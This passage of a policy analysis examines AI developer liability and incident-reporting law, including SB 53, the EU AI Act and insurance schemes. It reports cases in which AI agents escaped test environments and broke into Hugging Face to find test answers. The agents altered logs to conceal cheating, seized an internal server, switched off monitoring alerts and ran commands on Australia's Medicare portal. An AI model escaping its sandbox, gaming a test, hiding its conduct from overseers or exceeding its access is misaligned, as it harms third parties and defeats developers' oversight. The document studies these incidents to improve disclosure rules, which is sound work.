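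A company also can't pay more in damages than it is worth. If a company worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion in damage, it can pay for only 5% of it. Suppose a warning would cost the company $200 million in lost sales but cut the chance of the disaster by 1 in 1,000. On average, the warning would prevent $1 billion of damage but save the company only $50 million in liability, so the company is better off financially if it doesn't warn anyone.

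Friedman calls this the judgment-proof problem. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, of which the same company could pay about 0.3%. A developer owned by a giant technology company could pay more, if courts let victims collect from the parent company. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider full liability unfair.

### Would strict liability bring out more information?

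Anyone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil thinks the same rule should apply to frontier AI. Courts reserve the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, and they consider how grave the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier development could qualify, but they note that courts seldom add new activities and usually do not apply the rule to dangerous objects after the maker has sold them.

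They also worry that strict liability would discourage useful work, since developers would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. One of the three, Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that negligence should be the main basis for liability. Weil (2024) rejects the trio's view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives, arguing in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the risk developers impose on others.

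In a negligence case, victims can use a company's memo about a danger to show that it knew of the danger and did too little. This gives the company a reason not to investigate, as it does for makers of toxic chemicals. Under strict liability, the memo is less damaging because victims don't have to prove carelessness. The company must also pay for harm from dangers it failed to find, so it has more reason to investigate. But it might not publish more, because its findings could still help victims prove that its model caused the harm, and a warning would no longer count in its favour as evidence of care.

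In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says he would also let people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. Punitive damages, which exceed the claimant's loss, could make the developer pay for the larger disaster it risked. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a small accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe, of which $950 billion would go unpaid. The expected unpaid loss is $9.5 million. To recover that sum from small accidents alone, a court would have to add $950 million to the damages for each one.

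The calculation requires the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the probability were 1 in 10 million, the addition would be $9.5 million. If the probability were 1 in 1,000, the addition would be $95 billion, more than the company is worth. A developer facing such sums would also have a strong reason to hide small accidents, which are the best evidence outsiders could get. Weil's proposal would therefore need a separate duty to report incidents.

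### The Future of Life Institute's bill and its opposite

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would remove the uncertainty about strict liability. It declares frontier development abnormally dangerous. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, caused more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. They could not argue in their defense that the AI acted on its own.

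Under the bill, each developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole loss and could then claim a share from the others. A company that released a model's weights, the numbers that let others run it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after release. The bill exempts unaffiliated businesses and users that only use the model.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in a summary of the bill that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence. That is a good reason to drop the requirement to prove negligence. But victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the bill does not require developers to disclose information that could help them. It also does not require insurance, so victims would still collect only what the liable companies could pay.

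The bill also counts deaths from the cumulative operation of a company's models over any twelve months, so a hundred separate deaths like those in the ChatGPT suits could amount to a "catastrophic harm". This would bring the bill closer to injuries already being litigated, but a company that carefully counted such deaths would be collecting evidence against itself.

By contrast, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill as introduced in February, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. These harms include the death or serious injury of 100 people, according to Tech News Day's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial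 Intelligence* (2025) similarly proposes protecting developers who accept certification by authorised private bodies from liability for their customers' misuse.

These plans would produce more published documents than strict liability would. But a developer that earned immunity with a general report would have less reason to volunteer a specific and embarrassing test result. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly object that conditional immunity would weaken the incentive to do more than the rules require.

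### Making rivals and insurers pay

Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company could not. If the responsible company and five rivals were each worth $50 billion, together they could cover 30% of a $1 trillion loss, compared with 5% for the responsible company alone. This would bankrupt all six and leave $700 billion unpaid.

One objection to making rivals share a company's liability is that the company might take more risks. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would pay only after the responsible company had run out of money. He also proposes an antitrust exemption so that rivals could agree on safety practices. His scheme would do little if courts seldom held the responsible company liable, because there would seldom be a debt to share.

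Rival companies that might have to pay for each other's disasters would want to see each other's test results, and could understand them better than most regulators could. But they would all also gain if victims never saw the dangerous findings, so the public might learn nothing. Friedman suggests setting each company's share of the payments by a formula based on its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. A formula that used test results would measure risk more accurately, but companies would pay more when they found problems.

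The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 paired private insurance for American nuclear power with a government indemnity, and amendments in 1975 made all reactor operators contribute if an accident exceeds the responsible operator's cover. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends compulsory insurance for AI developers, with limited strict liability that would extend to events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) favours a non-profit mutual insurer owned by the developers, like one that serves the nuclear industry.

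Insurers' funds are also limited. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion in damages as an amount that insurers could cover fully or mostly, which is 2% of $1 trillion. Insurers would also struggle to set a price. A 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of paying out the full $20 billion gives an expected claim of $200,000 a year, while a 1 in 100 chance gives $200 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers may be unable to cover such uncertain risks at all, and that some scholars think insurers' power to make customers safer is often exaggerated.

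Insurance would probably extract more information from developers than strict or shared liability would. An insurer can ask for test results before it agrees to a policy, and it may refuse to pay if the developer concealed something important. But it would receive those results in confidence, and liability policies commonly forbid customers to admit fault without the insurer's consent. A law that made insurance compulsory could also require insurers to pass evidence of grave danger to a regulator, so that someone besides the two companies would see it before the harm occurred.

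### The six questions

| Question | American failure-to-warn law | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the information? | Makers and sellers of products; courts have not settled whether this includes AI developers | Manufacturers, including software developers |
| To whom? | Users, and sometimes others who could reduce the danger | Users, through warnings; claimants, when a court orders disclosure |
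| On what evidence? | A danger that an expert in the field knew or could have known | A defect that the most advanced accessible knowledge could reveal; for disclosure, a plausible claim |
| What, and by when? | The nature and gravity of the danger, before use and sometimes after sale | Adequate warnings with the product; relevant evidence once a court orders it |
| What may the holder withhold? | Technical details that people do not need to protect themselves | Evidence beyond what is necessary and proportionate; courts can protect trade secrets |
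| What follows a breach? | Damages after an injury, up to what the company can pay | Damages to injured individuals; refusal to disclose leads the court to presume a defect |

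## The Hugging Face intrusion and what AI safety laws require to be reported

Courts award damages only after an injury, when a warning can no longer prevent it. Some legislatures have therefore begun to require AI developers to report dangerous incidents, and sometimes dangerous findings, to the authorities. California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. Six months later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. State officials said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for reporting.

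### Who learned what, and when

AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 of them left OpenAI's closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

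Hugging Face knew about the attack first. It stopped the intruders, told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July. The company knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attacker. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but staff did not connect it with the attack. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its investigators knew an attacker had taken them. It had also found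 the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Each company had only part of the explanation until they shared their findings.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the intrusion, and wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that by OpenAI's own account the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The two accounts can be reconciled, because OpenAI's own tools produced an alert on 19 July that did not show that anyone outside the company had been attacked. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August.

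Hugging Face published a technical reconstruction on 27 July. The next day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also entered four accounts on four other services. On 26 August OpenAI published its full report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published their own review of the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI's report also revealed that some of its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier:

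- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the same message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI shut the server down and reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

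The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. So before the intrusion, OpenAI's staff had much of the evidence that its agents could escape, but that evidence was scattered among teams. The report describes OpenAI telling only one outsider, the software company, which needed to know about the flaw but not about the agents.

### What California counts as an incident

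After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned an expert study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 was meant to carry out the report's recommendations. A California Assembly committee described it as much narrower than the vetoed bill, with a "very light-touch approach".

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue.

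A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that one incident involving such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

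SB 53 sets no minimum probability, so in principle a risk can qualify while it is still unquantified. But developers must promptly report only critical safety incidents, which come in four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
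4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

July's events closely match two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded their developer's control. But the damage was far below the definition's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Although OpenAI lost control of the agents, the law requires a report of that only if somebody is hurt, and the same condition applies to the rule on model weights.

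The rule on deception is the only one that requires no harm, and it fits the facts better than the public debate suggested. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide that they had cheated. The test was meant to measure whether the models could attack an assigned target, so it was arguably not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. Whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe is harder to decide, and neither OpenAI nor a prosecutor could settle it with a probability. OpenAI could argue that the deception served only to pass a test. A prosecutor could argue that models able to break into a company and conceal it might do the same at a hospital or power station.

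Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state judged the hack to be below the reporting threshold. That is the natural reading of the three rules that require reporting only when there is harm. The outcome under the deception rule depends on how much evidence is needed to meet the "materially increased" standard, which the statute does not define.

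A later discovery may test the rule on deception more directly. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Those agents were doing real work, so the exception for tests would not obviously apply.

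### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The first report can be short, with the date, a plain description and the reasons the event qualifies, and the developer may amend it later. Members of the public can also report incidents.

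The developer does not have to tell the victim. If the July intrusion had qualified, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to inform the state but not Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but a less cooperative company could have left its victim searching for an unknown attacker.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary with the developers' names removed. A summary may show that incidents are becoming more frequent, but it will come too late to help possible victims respond to a particular incident.

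Employees can report risks that their company does not disclose, but SB 53's special protection covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A large developer must also let them report anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates. An engineer who maintained the server in OpenAI's tests might not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law could still protect reports of illegal conduct. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

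The penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of one year's revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under that clause if they don't.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the caption of its complaint cites older laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. It also accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has cooperated and that the suit singles it out for a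 problem every major AI company has. The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total up to $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents once each. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement to each customer.

### The same intrusion under other laws

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines these as events that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other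 serious harm.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois' is Senate Bill 315.

The dates in the table run from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack.

| Law | What it requires | Applied to the July intrusion |
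|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A report of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not covered, according to the state; otherwise due by 4 August |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Arguably covered as a serious cybersecurity breach, due by 25 July |
| New York, RAISE Act | A report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred; in force from January 2027 | Not yet in force; if it had been, due by 23 July, but only if the event met a definition close to California's |
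| Illinois, SB 315 | A framework similar to California's | Not covered if an incident must involve injury or mass harm, as most kinds do in California |

It is uncertain whether the EU's Act required a report, for two reasons. First, its duties apply to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype that did most of the hacking, so the case for a report would rest mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. Second, it is debatable whether access to five datasets amounts to serious harm, though a breach of data protection law might count if the files held personal data.

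OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July met every deadline in the table, so a shorter deadline would not have improved its response to the intrusion itself. The definition of a reportable incident matters more. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its own servers. If OpenAI had been required to report this, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July. A 48-hour deadline would have expired on 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed the tests and four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An official reading the report might have asked why OpenAI was resuming them.

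### Reports of events and reports of risk

The laws in the table mostly require reports of events that have already happened. A report of risk instead describes what might happen, based on evidence such as a test in which a model shows it could help design a pathogen. Events are easier to regulate because an outsider can check whether they occurred. But a law that requires only reports of harmful events will produce no information about a new kind of catastrophe until the first one happens.

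The server takeover on 5 July was a near miss. It harmed no outsider, but it was an actual event and good evidence of what the agents might do next. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. Under that definition, a developer could report the takeover without estimating the chance of a worse one.

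SB 53 does require some reports of risk. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments and their results. It may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must explain why.

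Suppose a large developer finds on 1 April that an unreleased model can guide a novice through most of the steps to making a dangerous virus. If employees use the model and the company assesses the resulting risk, the state might receive a summary of the assessment on 30 June. If the company has stopped using the model and never releases it, neither requirement clearly applies. A developer could also argue that testing a model is part of development, not "internal use". The definition of catastrophic risk lists development and use separately, which gives this argument some support.

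SB 53 does not require the company to report the finding at the time of discovery. The European Code is somewhat stricter before a release, since companies must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time the model reaches the market. Like SB 53, it focuses mainly on models that companies intend to sell. By contrast, section 8(e) requires an American chemical company to report an alarming study within 30 days, even if no one has fallen ill.

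The United States previously had a broader federal rule. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to give the government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Major AI companies have since signed an agreement with the White House, but it is not binding.

### Proposed repairs

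On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) calls OpenAI the first major AI company to seek changes to the law. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* describes OpenAI's earlier position more carefully, noting that its August 2025 letter to Newsom warned against a patchwork of state rules but did not name SB 53.

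In a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposes that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defines these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" is an improvement because the duty would not depend on an injury. Naming training and evaluation would also remove the doubt about internal use. But a duty to monitor would not, by itself, inform anyone outside the company. The definition would also leave out the server takeover of 5 July, since the server belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI separately asked for stronger cybersecurity rules to stop models from getting around internal controls.

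Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted his original proposal. That bill, SB 1047, would have required a report within 72 hours when an incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. These incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for. The requirement would probably have covered the July intrusion and perhaps the server takeover, although developers could still have argued about what "demonstrably" meant. SB 1047 also contained stricter duties unrelated to reporting, so Newsom's veto was not a judgement on the definition of an incident alone.

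Singer and colleagues wrote in November that California should make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how officials will sort the reports. The panel of four experts that advised Newsom made more specific proposals on 18 November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the proposals would widen incident reporting, cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown. Such an order would impose a duty to take precautions, which would need stronger evidence than a duty to report. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

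US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to give information about advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme, and would forbid them to release a model if they did not comply. Officials could then look for dangers before an incident occurred, but a model kept inside a company would get less attention unless officials asked about it.

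### What wider reporting would cost

If developers had to report every suspicious act in testing, officials would soon stop reading the reports. OpenAI reviewed millions of test and training records after the intrusion. Suppose a company has one million such records, ten of which show an agent attacking an outside system. A screening program catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It produces about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than 1% of them are genuine.

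A law can avoid this by requiring companies to investigate first and report only confirmed cases in which an agent gained unauthorised access. OpenAI reportedly acknowledged 80 incidents, which suggests how many reports such a law might produce, though some of the incidents may not have involved unauthorised access. If each report took 27 hours to prepare, the average that EPA estimated for a first notice about a chemical, all 80 would take 2,160 hours, slightly more than one employee's working year. Officials could manage 80 reports if they ranked them by severity.

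Secrecy is a more serious concern, because a full account of how an agent escaped could help someone attack another company. But a first report needs to include only the fact that an agent escaped, what it reached and whether it is still active. OpenAI privately gave the software's maker the technical details on 6 July, as security researchers commonly do. A law could likewise require prompt notice to a regulator and any victim, with details of the method going only to the people who have to fix the flaw. The regulator would need secure systems, since a collection of such reports would be valuable to thieves.

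The legislature also wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations already excludes most of them, and few companies that can afford so much computing would struggle to write a short report. However, the threshold counts the computing used for both a model's original training and later changes to it, so a small firm that adapts another company's very large model might be covered. A clear exemption for such firms would solve this better than a narrow definition of incidents for everyone.

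The hardest objection to answer is that companies might monitor less if they had to report everything they discovered. According to NPR, OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that does not monitor may never have to report one. The duty to monitor that OpenAI has proposed would help if the law also required companies to report what they found. Together, the two duties would have given OpenAI a reason to investigate the signs in May and somewhere to report the results.

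### The six questions

| Question | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the information? | Frontier developers; only large ones send risk summaries and face fines | Companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU |
| To whom? | The Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency; not the victim | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
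| On what evidence? | Usually death, injury or mass harm; deception that shows a greater catastrophic risk also counts | A serious incident involving the model; for risk reports, the release of a model |
| What, and by when? | A short account within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; risk summaries about every three months | Incident reports within 2 to 15 days; a risk report by the time of release |
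| What may the holder withhold? | Trade secrets and security details in published documents; incident reports stay out of public records | Confidential details from the public, but not from the AI Office where it needs them |
| What follows a breach? | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

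## OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal: disclosure at the company's discretion

Three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another of the company's agents entered a website where the Australian government publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent did little damage, and OpenAI eventually reported the incident. But no law specified whether the company had to notify anyone, or by when.

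### From the portal to the prime minister

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, eastern Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute and then turned to the Medicare portal. Many reports give the date as 18 June, which it still was in California.

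The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server through the public interface without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

On 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, at a senator's request. Information Age, a magazine published by the Australian Computer Society, used them to reconstruct what happened next:

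- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs.
- At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- At 2.12 p.m. on 11 September, the agency's staff saw the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, rated its impact "low", told the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline.
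- On 17 September the responsible minister's advisers heard about it.
- On 19 September the news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public later that month. His office had learned of the intrusion 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, at least 29 more passed before the company sent its email, and the last nine passed within the government.

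### Why OpenAI waited

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

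OpenAI had some reason to be careful. It was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A hasty notice might have named the wrong server or caused needless alarm.

But waiting also put Australia at risk. The flaw remained open until 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI had recorded it, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it. Services Australia also had logs that OpenAI lacked. Once its staff knew about the intrusion, they searched those logs to check whether the agent had done anything beyond what the email described. Earlier notice would have let them start that search while OpenAI was trying to answer the same question alone.

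Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles in early September and did not mention the breach. Kwon told the inquiry that Altman had not known about it, although others at OpenAI had. Under section 8(e), the American rule on toxic chemicals, the company would have counted as knowing as soon as the finding reached any employee able to understand it.

Australian ministers objected to how OpenAI gave notice as well as to the delay. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister responsible for technology, said that companies must report incidents promptly, fully and to the right place, and that OpenAI had not done so. The email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified, and it went to the inbox that an outside researcher would use to report a flaw. It disclosed that the model had used the flaw to read and create files, but a busy analyst could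 easily have mistaken the email for a routine tip.

Kwon accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Sending it counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company could probably have stayed silent without being noticed. But Australia learned of an intrusion into its own systems only because the intruder's developer chose to report it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies acknowledged at the hearing that they could choose whether to notify the authorities, and that both said they would welcome a legal duty. Kwon said that OpenAI had been trying to develop its own standard and that a law could supply one.

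### When the notice would have been due

It is not clear that either New York's coming 72-hour rule or California's 15-day rule would have covered an intrusion that injured nobody, but comparing OpenAI's email with the two deadlines shows how late it was. The result depends heavily on when the reporting period is taken to begin.

| Start of the clock | Due under a 72-hour rule | Due under a 15-day rule |
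|---|---|---|
| 19 June, the intrusion | 22 June; 80 days late | 4 July; 68 days late |
| 12 August, OpenAI's internal record | 15 August; 26 days late | 27 August; 14 days late |
| 26 August, if OpenAI dated discovery from then | 29 August; 12 days late | 10 September; on time |
| 7 September, if OpenAI dated discovery from then | 10 September; on time | 22 September; 12 days early |

Only the first two starting dates come from the record. The others are the earliest dates of "discovery" that would have made the email on time under each rule. A company might defend such a date by arguing that it had not discovered an incident until its investigators confirmed what happened. Two weeks of investigation would then be enough to make a late notice timely under the 15-day rule. If legislators chose a three-day deadline over a 15-day one, a loose definition of discovery could easily add back the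 12 days they had cut.

The first internal record is a better starting point for a reporting deadline than the end of an investigation, since it is usually a dated document that a regulator can demand. As in California, the first report can be short and open to later correction. Staff may put off writing things down, but a regulator could limit this by requiring companies to keep their agents' activity logs and monitoring alerts, which have their own dates.

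Starting the notice period at the internal record would not shorten the 54-day delay before it. OpenAI had its agent's run in its files but looked for such incidents only after the Hugging Face attack. Starting the period at the intrusion would be unfair to a company that monitored carefully and still missed something. A law could instead start it when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the intrusion, though this could lead to disputes over what careful monitoring involves. If OpenAI had spotted the intrusion on the day it happened, a 15-day notice would have been due on 4 July, a week before its agents reached Hugging Face. It is uncertain whether anyone would have acted on the notice, because OpenAI's staff had already seen other warning signs and let the tests continue.

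### What companies do when they can choose

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it linked them to the attack, and told the public a day later. It took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. One difference is that Hugging Face had already announced an attack by an unknown agent, whereas Services Australia had noticed nothing. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a company has more to gain from speaking quickly when the victim is already looking for the culprit. Victims who don't know they have been attacked need notice most, but they can't press for it.

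Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The disclosure came three to four months after the earliest of those evaluations, a gap similar to that in the Medicare case. But Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company's investigation had been running since the Hugging Face hack. If that investigation first uncovered the breaches, Anthropic disclosed them within about two weeks of finding them. Anthropic also told the inquiry that it had found no breaches of Australian government systems.

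Both companies therefore searched their own records after the Hugging Face attack became public. This is good evidence that disclosure helps people other than the victim, since the public account gave every developer a reason to do the same.

OpenAI has since set itself deadlines. On 18 September an employee in the Australian minister's office, citing news reports, wrote that OpenAI would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Counted from 12 August, these periods would have ended on 20 and 28 August. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready and how much investigation it needs, and the employee mentioned no deadline for incidents that need more than a minor investigation. The employee was not sure whether either deadline would cover the Medicare breach.

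Kwon went further at the October hearing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately, send them regular updates and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. These commitments would have fixed most of what went wrong in August. But OpenAI can withdraw them, and nobody can fine it merely for missing a deadline it set itself.

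Developers' published safety frameworks are less useful in a case like this because they focus on a model's capabilities. In its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, Google DeepMind wrote that it aims to share information with suitable authorities when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. An agent that breaks into a statistics portal while researching skin medicines may be far below that level. Google DeepMind also decides for itself whether a model has reached it, and "aims to" leaves the company free not to share.

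### Sharing between rivals

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. These developers run similar agents in similar test environments, so when one reports a weakness, the others can check for it at once. Services Australia is not a member, so the agreement would have helped it only if somebody had passed the information on.

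Each company also has a commercial reason to receive warnings without sending any. Suppose there are six developers. The sender of a warning loses 5 through lost customers and embarrassment, while each of the other five gains 3. If all six send one warning each, every company gains 15 and loses 5, for a net gain of 10. A company that stays silent while the others send warnings keeps the whole 15. If every company reasons this way, nobody sends anything. A signed agreement helps only if members can tell when one of them has withheld a warning, which is difficult when the incident took place on that company's own computers.

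Companies sometimes cite competition law as another reason for caution. American antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to fix prices or restrict output, and regulators are suspicious when competitors exchange sensitive commercial plans. But in 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission jointly said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A description of how an agent got around its restrictions is more like cyber threat information than pricing information.

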